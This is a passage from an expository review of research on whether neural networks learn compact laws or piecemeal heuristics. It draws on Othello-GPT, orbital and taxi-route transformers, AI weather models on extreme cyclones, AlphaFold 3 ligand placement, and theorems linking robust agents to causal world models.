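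The researchers could then change the network's representation of the board. Adding the direction for "mine" to the activity gave a square to the player about to move, and this reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one set of rules, while one that codes them as black and white would need two. A human would probably have described the board by colour, as Li and colleagues did, so a compact variable can look complicated to a researcher who starts with the wrong concepts.

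### Many local rules for one board

The network predicts every move from a single set of variables, the state of the board, which is what a unificationist would hope to find. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each concerned with a small part of it. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm for this, but thought it less likely.

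*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule used by a neuron near the start of the network. If the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule does not depend on whose discs were on those squares or on whether another disc traps them at the far end, so it must sometimes be wrong. The network's high accuracy implies that other neurons compensate for its errors.

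Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, which helps pick out legal moves, trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced neurons of this kind with the fitted trees, but much less well when they removed the neurons.

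A more precise test removed only the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its former value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore matter for their own patterns, but they are not the whole mechanism, because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in most positions. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits, found by other researchers, that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't follow rules of this type.

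The rules of Othello fit into a sentence or two. The rule for trapping discs becomes 960 patterns if it is written out separately for every playable square, every direction and every possible number of trapped discs. Othello-GPT seems to store many local versions of this rule, whereas a programmer would write it once and apply it everywhere. These versions are more closely related than the entries of an arbitrary table, since one template generates them all. But the template is part of the researcher's description, and the network does not appear to use it as a shared computation.

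Othello-GPT's solution is long partly because of the network's design, and training may not be at fault. A program that replayed the game would update the board after each move, up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would need as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight. A reader who commented on Lin and colleagues' report argued that many local rules applied in parallel may be close to the best that this architecture can do. The network also cannot apply one set of weights to each square of the board in turn. A different architecture might store the same knowledge more compactly.

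### Parallel mechanisms

A network may also have more than one way of producing the same answer. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than all 64 squares of the board, although they had expected it to complete the board first. They suggest that a simpler method is enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Altering the network's record of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network still used that record, apparently alongside the simpler method.

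Beckmann and Queloz regard parallel mechanisms as a major difference between language models and people. They argue that these models have forms of understanding, including the kind that comes from replacing memorised facts with a circuit that connects them. But a model that learns such a circuit can keep using its cruder methods alongside it. Claude, for example, answers 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. A person who has learned how to add has little reason to make a separate estimate each time.

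Finding an elegant circuit therefore does not show that it accounts for all of a model's success. A model could use Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix and also rely on rules unrelated to it. But a network with parallel mechanisms can still be unified, as in modular addition, where the five clocks share one formula. The two methods in Othello-GPT appear to have much less in common, since one relies on the whole board and the other apparently does not.

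### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues (2025), whom Freeborn cites in support of his hypothesis, used pictures to show the contrast between unified and fragmented networks. They started with Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the site bred new variations from them. A small network draws each image by computing each point's colour from its coordinates. One line of breeding had produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, and the two pictures were almost indistinguishable.

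They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, some weights controlled meaningful features. One opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, similar changes warped the picture in ways that matched no part of a face. Its internal neurons also produced irregular patches, while many in the evolved network produced clean, symmetrical shapes.

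Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits up what could be a single thing, such as the symmetry of the two halves of the face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it. They hypothesise that large models may be organised in the same way, and that this could harm their ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

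The pictures show convincingly that networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structure, but they are weaker evidence about large models. The trained network had to reproduce only a single image, so its task didn't reward representing a mouth that could open. Training on millions of faces, with mouths both open and closed, does reward representing the difference. The two networks also differed in more than their training method. People arrived at the evolved network over many generations by choosing images that appealed to them, without a target skull to copy. This selection may have favoured networks in which small changes produced recognisable variations.

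Gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks, as the networks trained on modular addition show. Those networks had to cover a family of related cases, so their training encouraged the reuse of parts more than the skull network's did.

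## Testing whether a predictor has learned the underlying law

Examining a network neuron by neuron is slow, and its output may not reveal how it works, as the two skulls show. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed testing a network from the outside by teaching it a new task. Someone who knows Newton's laws needs very few examples to work out both a planet's next position and the force on it. If a network predicts orbits by the same laws, it should also learn to predict forces from a few examples.

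### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read a network's activations as ordinary probes do. It has four steps:

1. Postulate a law by naming the state, meaning the quantities on which everything else depends. For a planet and its star, these are the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Make up many small datasets in which each output depends only on the state.
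3. Fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs.

Many different functions of the state can fit a small dataset, so the predictions in step 4 have no single right answer. The researchers therefore look for a pattern across datasets. Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line and steps right (R) or left (L). The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at the second position. Each dataset gives every position a random label of 0 or 1. In every dataset, a network that tracks the position should give the two sequences matching labels.

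For cases like this, with a limited number of states, the test gives two scores:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

Here m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for the input x, φ(x) is the state that x leads to, and the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high if the network tends to make the same prediction for inputs that lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if it tends to make different predictions for inputs that lead to different states. A network that always predicts 0 gets a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

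For planets, whose states vary continuously, they measure how closely the predictions for two inputs agree across datasets:

I(x, x′) = −E[(m(x) − m(x′))²].

They compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. A network that generalises by the postulated law should group inputs the same way the oracle does.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, leaving out the planets' small pull on one another. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded either every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

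The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of 100 datasets of 100 examples. The copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

They also tested directly whether the network could predict forces. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the others. The oracle predicted the forces well by looking up the two labelled points with the most similar states.

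Next, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then described its predictions using symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on the star's mass or the distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program found Newton's law all five times when it was applied to the oracle's predictions.

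Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics and behaved as if it used a different law for each sample. The oracle's success shows that the program would have found Newton's law if the network's predictions had followed it. But the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network, so the network can hardly have had a separate law for each. More probably, no short formula fitted its predictions and the program fitted the quirks of each sample. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it had learned a collection of partial rules.

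A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the strength of the force on it cannot be calculated from its positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by giving the network two true values from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it still showed only a weak bias towards Newtonian mechanics.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the true force values at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. All three models date from 2025, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

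### Walkers and board games

The networks scored well with only two positions on the line, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. At five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both always predicted legal moves.

After fine-tuning on the same small datasets, a transformer previously trained on Othello game records scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict millions of games gave the network no useful bias towards the state of the board.

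Other results in the same paper make that hard to accept. When Vafa and colleagues trained both transformers to predict which colour had more discs, the one already trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%, and it also did better at two similar tasks. Training on games had clearly taught it something about the board that it could reuse. The coin-toss labels may explain the discrepancy, because two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, so knowledge of individual squares helps little. Across the networks the researchers trained, though, better scores did go with better results on the three natural tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

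They also found that networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for telling boards apart only when the difference affects which moves are legal, now or later.

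### Good directions from a strange map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion without fine-tuning. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The transformers predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route.

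Legal moves can be poor evidence that a model has learned a map, as a variant of the game Connect 4 shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore compared longer sequences. A model that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and should allow different sets of continuations after two routes that end at different intersections.

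The transformers did badly on these tests. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the generated routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The transformers also became much worse at reaching destinations when forced to take detours.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the activations of one of these transformers, which had learned from random walks through the streets, and reports that it contained an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to move the taxi, in effect, to a different intersection one block from its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never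 chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when they substituted a random intersection.

The researchers trace the bad routes to how the network stores its position. More than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so their codes overlap. The code for the current position weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The code for another intersection can then dominate, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When the researchers strengthened the correct code after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detours still failed, so a weak position code doesn't fully explain the failures.

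This reply does not apply to all the taxi networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 17% of intersections in a network of the same size trained on nearly shortest routes, and that network completed just 0.2% of detours. The original verdict seems right for that network, even though it had the same training objective as the one that learned a usable map.

An accurate map of Manhattan, with its 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, is far more compact than a list of routes, because it can be used to find routes between about 21 million pairs of starting points and destinations. But it is still not compact in the way that Newton's laws are, because no short rule generates all the intersections and streets.

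### Which changes lead to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbital transformer had not learned about forces and identified three obstacles.

One is tokenization. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins with a token for each. A token starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly. The direction in the network's token embeddings that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. A network that cannot measure distances accurately has little chance of computing an inverse-square force. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error of this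 internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Using fewer bins has a drawback too, because wider bins hide more of the effect of gravity. Each of the 7,000 bins is about 0.0143 AU wide. The Earth's movement in one week differs from its movement in the week before by about 0.0145 AU, or roughly one bin. For Neptune the difference is nearly 900 times smaller than a bin, so the curve of its path shows up only over much longer periods.

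A network can predict continuous coordinates instead of bins, but its small errors then compound because it predicts each position from its own slightly wrong earlier ones. The predicted planet soon falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

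Even with these two changes, the network learned ellipses instead of Newton's law. The remaining obstacle was the context length, the number of earlier positions the network receives as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

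Newton's law explains why two positions make such a difference. For a short time step Δt, it gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms just repeat the last step, so a network that sees two positions has to supply the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

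The equation also makes the probe result less impressive. Subtracting the first two terms from a correct prediction leaves the acceleration, so the force will be easy to read from any two-position network that predicts well. The law it learned is also narrow, because every planet in this dataset orbits a star of the same mass. If the masses varied, the network would need at least a third position to determine how strongly the star pulls. The researchers also chose a limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, which comes close to what Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out".

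Longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone favours Kepler's ellipse. The inductive bias probe tests only for the law that the researchers postulate, so a network can fail a test for Newton's law and still contain another compact structure, such as the ellipse.

### Whether adaptation destroys what it looks for

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a network by fine-tuning it may destroy the structure researchers are looking for, because fine-tuning changes the network's weights. They took a transformer of the same size, trained on orbits, and kept its weights fixed while they trained a linear probe to read the force from one of its later layers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. When they instead fine-tuned the whole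 network to predict forces, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe given only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing supplied much of the information.

They blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning. The network had been trained on stars of many masses, but all the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while its mass was as easy to read as before.

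Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to predict a simulated supernova but did so poorly. A probe could barely read the gas's internal energy from the fixed activations, with a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, which means that the network learned the quantity during fine-tuning.

The evidence that the orbital network contains an inverse-square law is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. The formula selected from symbolic regression on the probe's readings was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. Two simpler candidates had no inverse-square term, and one of them, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. For Venus, the correlation was only about 0.4. The probe recovered a quantity that varies much as the force does, which is well short of recovering Newton's law. Even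 so, the result conflicts with the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, which says that without the right built-in assumptions the law "is impossible to learn".

It is also unclear how much damage fine-tuning did in the original experiment. Internò and colleagues list a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.001, five times the rate Vafa and colleagues selected for force vectors after trying several. A higher learning rate can overwrite more of what the model learned in pretraining.

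A more recent experiment suggests that fine-tuning does measure something about the original network. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbital transformers on the same 25 force values per orbit. They scored each predicted force direction by the cosine of its angle to the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A plain transformer averaged 0.337. A transformer that used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict changes in its own activations for each body averaged 0.544. If fine-tuning erased whatever a network had encoded about forces, the two should have done about equally badly.

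When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without retraining the networks, the second transformer kept its lead, by 0.413 to 0.271. But these results come from a single training run of each network, and a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. A third design, which computed interactions between pairs of bodies, predicted ordinary orbits with less than half the second transformer's squared error but did not learn force directions as well.

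### Probing, intervention and adaptation

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. Probes may be able to decode several different descriptions of the world from the same activations, which is partly why Vafa and colleagues prefer to test how a network adapts to new tasks.

A probe can also miss errors in how a network predicts the next state from the current one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They planned the cart's movements with a perfect simulator, then added noise to the simulator's forecasts. The plans got worse, but probes still read the current state perfectly because the noise affected only the forecasts. They also found trained agents that performed such tasks well even though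 their internal forecasts were inaccurate after a few steps.

Interventions can show that a network uses the information it encodes. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position, the network gave the correct turn for the new position. Interventions on Othello-GPT provided similar evidence that it uses its representation of the board.

Adapting a trained network to new examples tests whether its earlier learning guides its new learning. If the trained network succeeds where an untrained one fails on the same examples, the original training must have taught it something it can reuse. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may never have learned the law, may hold it in a form that fine-tuning cannot easily use, or may have lost it during fine-tuning.

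Whether a network contains compact explanatory structure depends on how it produces its correct answers, so the claim needs evidence from interventions. Probes help researchers decide where to intervene. Successful adaptation to a new task would suggest that the structure has wide range, but the claim does not require it. For example, a network could calculate every orbit from a single force law and still be unable to output the force after 25 examples.

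A network can use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, so researchers also have to show that the few parts they found account for most of its performance, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

The orbital studies have relied on fine-tuning and probes, but researchers could also edit the network's activations. They could look for the direction that encodes the force, increase the encoded force by 10%, and check whether the predicted path bends more sharply by the right amount. If the same edit worked for near and distant planets and for light and heavy stars, the network would be using one law for all of them. If it worked only for some kinds of orbit, the network would probably be combining several partial rules.

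## Compact structure and performance under distribution shift

A network that computed every orbit from one force law should also accurately predict the orbits of planets unlike any in its training data. In any subject, if a single rule produces all of a network's answers, each correct answer on a familiar case is evidence for that rule, and therefore for its answers on unfamiliar cases. When the answers come from many separate rules, a correct answer supports only the rules that produced it. Votsis's criterion measures this difference.

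Suppose two models learn how far a stone falls in a given time, from drops lasting up to four seconds. Without air resistance, the true distance after t seconds is 4.9t² metres. The first model predicts 5.025t², which has the right form but a slightly wrong constant. The second joins the correct distances at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds with straight lines. On new drops of up to four seconds, both models have a root-mean-square error of 0.89 metres.

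| Time | True distance | One rule | Four segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 30.6 m | 31.4 m | 31.9 m |
| 6 seconds | 176.4 m | 180.9 m | 147.0 m |
| 10 seconds | 490.0 m | 502.5 m | 284.2 m |

The rule and the segments had equal test scores, but at ten seconds the rule is wrong by 12.5 metres and the segments by 206 metres, because the last segment continues in a straight line.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

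*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many failures outside the training conditions under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In one of the paper's examples, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise each scan's hospital from a metal token visible in the image. It combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make fairly good predictions without much information about the patient's lungs.

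D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that a training procedure may not determine how a network behaves in new conditions. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The networks scored almost equally on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

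A network that fails under distribution shift may still have learned a compact rule rather than a collection of partial ones. "Identify the hospital" is a very compact rule, and simplicity bias can make training favour rules like it. The failure shows only that the network had no rule that worked in the new conditions.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting allows a more controlled test, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a network that forecasts global weather a few hours ahead and then uses that forecast as the input for the next one. They started from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so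 the researchers removed every snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms in the top three of the five hurricane categories. For comparison, they made a dataset of the same size by removing other snapshots at random, and trained five networks on each dataset.

The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones as well as the networks trained on strong storms did. But they could not forecast the strength of the 20 Category 5 storms in the test. When Hurricane Lee intensified in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms took its pressure below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the other networks had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five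 days. When forecasts started from storms already stronger than any in their training data, these networks weakened the storms towards the range in that data.

Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a law. Above the layer of air that the surface slows down, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation. This balance holds for storms of any strength. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts violated it, and training on strong storms made no clear difference. The networks that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well therefore did so without reproducing one of the main laws that govern them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the others failed mainly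 because they had no examples of comparable storms.

The networks did transfer some of what they learned from one ocean to another. Those trained without strong storms in the western Pacific, but with strong storms elsewhere, forecast intensification in all 13 Pacific test storms, and for three of them did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Intense storms outside the tropics have equally low central pressures, but training on them did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. What the networks learned about strong tropical storms was still much narrower than the laws of air flow.

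### Why hurricane forecasts succeed

AI models nevertheless predict the paths of hurricanes very well, and weather services have begun to use or test them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these models with the leading physics-based ensemble, which runs many slightly different simulations to show the range of possible outcomes.

For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the ensemble did. Its advantage was greater for the weather around the cyclones than for global weather. It still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

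These successes are compatible with FourCastNet's failure. The models in use were trained on decades of weather that includes very strong storms. Sun and colleagues point out that a cyclone's path also depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. The AI models' advantage can disappear when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly.

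FGN also reproduced the tendency of wind speed to rise as central pressure falls, although its training scored each variable at each place separately. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be unchanged if every forecast wind speed were 20% too low. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore do not treat the correlation as evidence that the model learned an explicit physical mechanism.

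Record-breaking weather might be a more direct test of extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that physics-based models solve equations that do not change when weather passes a historical record, while AI models learn from past weather. They describe a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in which AI models underestimated how often new records would occur and by how much they would exceed the old ones. The errors grew with the margin by which the old record was exceeded, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have limited ability to extrapolate.

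The same pattern can appear even when a model forecasts the average perfectly. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The average is 40, so if the temperature reaches 42 and breaks the record, the forecast is two degrees too low. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study each gave a single forecast of the average, so their errors on record days do not show that they failed to extrapolate.

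Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI models that assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. On records set in 2022, these models beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold at almost every margin and forecast length, though their advantage in wind shrank for more extreme records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same for record heat in every region they examined and confirmed it with weather station readings. Even for models that give a single forecast, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depended strongly on how the scores weighted missed events against false alarms, although the forecasts contained similar amounts of information.

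However, a record in these studies is the most extreme value for one place in one month of the year, so a record-breaking value can still fall within the range of the training data. A temperature of 35 degrees could be unprecedented for a northern town in May but normal for a town further south, and the network has trained on data from both. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data, so their test requires much more extrapolation. Together, the results suggest that networks can transfer what they have learned between places with similar weather, but they don't establish that networks can predict the behaviour of storms stronger than any in their training data.

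### Proteins without a binding site

Drug designers need to know where a small molecule, or ligand, attaches to a protein. On a standard test set, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within two ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method that also had to find the attachment site. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested what AlphaFold 3 and three similar models would predict if the causes of the attachment were removed.

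The researchers began with the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the protein help hold the negatively charged ATP in place. The researchers removed these attractions by replacing every amino acid at the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid. All four predictors still put ATP in the same place. They then replaced the amino acids with phenylalanine instead, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push ATP out. Two predictors left ATP entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

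The predictors could have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data. But the result was similar for the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that was not in the data. Three of the four predictors placed the inhibitor correctly in the normal protein and kept it almost exactly there through every change to the binding site. The researchers then altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and gave them to AlphaFold 3. Among its more confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly in the normal protein. After the changes, between 42% and 52% still placed it in the original position.

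This test is partly unfair, because the predictors must place the ligand somewhere even when it would not bind, and they were trained on structures of molecules that do bind. If the rest of the protein looks like CDK2, the usual pocket is a sensible guess. The overlapping atoms are a clearer failure, because a predictor that had learned how atoms repel one another would avoid them wherever it put the ligand.

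The predictors did respond to some chemical changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which made it bulkier and weakened its attraction to the protein. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition, AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 barely moved it. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) adds that such models have difficulty with proteins longer than those they trained on. It argues that a protein's length is a feature of the dataset rather than a physical variable, so this difficulty suggests the models have not adequately captured the physics.

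### What robust performance implies

These experiments looked for robustness in networks whose structure was uncertain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead reasoned from robustness to structure. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that performs well under many distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data.

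A distribution shift can be represented as an intervention, an outside change to one or more variables, such as switching on a sprinkler. An agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable average score and its own average score. If the agent's regret is low under a large enough set of interventions, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

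The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet and gets one point if it is right. Switching on the sprinkler leaves the lawn wet with an unknown probability p. The experimenter tells the agent that she will switch on the sprinkler but that, with probability 1 − q, she will also dry the lawn by hand. The lawn will then be wet with probability qp, so an ideal agent bets on "wet" only when qp is more than one half. She raises q step by step. If the agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at q = 0.625, she can work out from its bets alone that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

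An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.04 points might switch anywhere between q = 0.6 and q = 0.65, so the experimenter can only conclude that p is between about 0.77 and 0.83. A similar procedure with the sprinkler off gives the probability that the lawn is wet anyway, and the difference between the two probabilities is the sprinkler's effect. Pearl finds this kind of knowledge missing from curve fitting, because records of how often the sprinkler was on and the lawn was wet are not enough to show which caused the other.

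The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on all the variables that matter to the score, which is far more than any of the networks above has achieved. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change those variables. This is true of a doctor making a diagnosis but not of a driver turning the wheel. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The original theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that performs well without being told could do as well if told, by ignoring the information.

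Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each goal consists of up to n steps, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, then the agent's choices determine P to within

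√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an action that works half the time, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals reveals the action's success probability to within 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect one gives the same guarantee if it can handle 101-step goals.

This proof also relies on a switch between two options. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. It can press a red button and then try to have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and try to have it open more than k times. The best choice is blue for every k up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, so a researcher can infer the 70% from the value of k at which the robot switches. An agent that pursues only immediate results faces no such choice, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities.

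The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved a version that requires only low average regret. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random, although the models recovered from agents that act partly at random are less accurate.

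The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they may not show which of two simultaneous events caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

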